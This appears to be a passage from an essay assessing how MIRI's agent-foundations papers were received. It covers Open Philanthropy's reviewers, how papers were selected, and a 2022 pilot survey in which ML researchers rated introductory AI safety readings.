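He also quoted an email from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measured progress mainly by conceptual clarity. Yudkowsky expected the most important ideas to be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that", and took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He wanted to state problems so clearly that future graduate students would see they were unsolved. Reviewers who rewarded technical difficulty would therefore undervalue the work he cared about most.

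Unlike the other papers, the HOL paper was meant to encourage people who build proof-checking software to develop tools for AI systems that change themselves, or so Soares hoped. He recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely. It appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, and its external reviewer clearly knew that field well. Writing for an existing research community may have helped, but the paper was also harder to produce than the others, so presentation alone can't explain its good reception.

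In the later forum discussion, Soares said MIRI could reach a wider audience gradually. If it first convinced a small group of researchers that its problems mattered, they could help produce the teaching material and institutional support needed to reach others. This plan didn't require many early citations from NeurIPS authors.

### How representative were the readers and the papers?

A commenter on Dewey's post objected that all four advisors favoured approaches based on machine learning or had a background in it. Another replied that Christiano had first pursued MIRI's approach, and that nobody outside MIRI was likely to know it better. All four advisors had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so none of them would count as an outside reader under the author test for mainstream citations.

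Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the problem more deeply. But people who like an idea also tend to spend longer on it, so his optimism doesn't show that other readers would have become more optimistic if they had spent more time on it.

The external reviewers were more independent, but few of them seem to have worked in machine learning. Judging by the public reviews, only the two who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* were specialists in the field, and Soares thought that paper the least likely to impress anyone. Even if 30% of such specialists would have liked it, there would be about a 50% chance that two chosen at random would both dislike it.

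The selection of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and it wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over MIRI's earlier work with Christiano. Soares said later that MIRI had offered *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, but that the paper didn't meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria. He had given it at least a 40 percent chance of a good external review, more than any of the papers in the table. He also said the important result in *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* was that their methods were hard to combine, which neither paper showed by itself.

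*Logical Induction*, a stronger paper, came out of the attempt to combine them. One outside expert's high opinion of it was the main reason Open Philanthropy made the larger grant to MIRI in 2017. When Open Philanthropy made a further grant in 2019, it still saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before.

Some researchers may have avoided MIRI's ideas without reading the papers. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. These researchers would have known that the work existed, but their not citing it wouldn't reflect a judgement of its content.

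The reviews are good evidence that visibility wasn't the only problem, since careful readers raised specific objections and MIRI accepted several of them. But the reviews don't show how many other researchers would have shared those objections. A paper can be widely cited without convincing most of its readers, so the work could have received many more citations if thousands of people had read it.

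### A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers

A pilot study in 2022 had a better sample of mainstream researchers. Its organisers randomly selected people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. About 28 of them scored eight introductory readings and talks on AI safety from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The participants preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. They ranked a series of posts by Steinhardt first and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger of power-seeking AI last. Common complaints were that the material was too philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence.

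This fits the idea that framing affects how researchers receive safety work, but 28 people are too few for a precise ranking. If individual scores typically varied by 1.5 points, each average would be uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. Everyone also read the talks in the same order, so an early talk could have affected the scores of later ones. Some of the favourites put less emphasis on human extinction than the rest did, so style was not the only difference.

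The choice of material is a bigger limitation. The organisers chose mostly short pieces, many of them aimed at machine learning researchers, and none was a paper on agent theory. Someone who dislikes a philosophical talk about the future of AI might still enjoy a theorem about logical uncertainty. The organisers also asked the raters to read the material, so the ratings can't show how many would have found it on their own. The ratings date from at least three years after the papers compared here.
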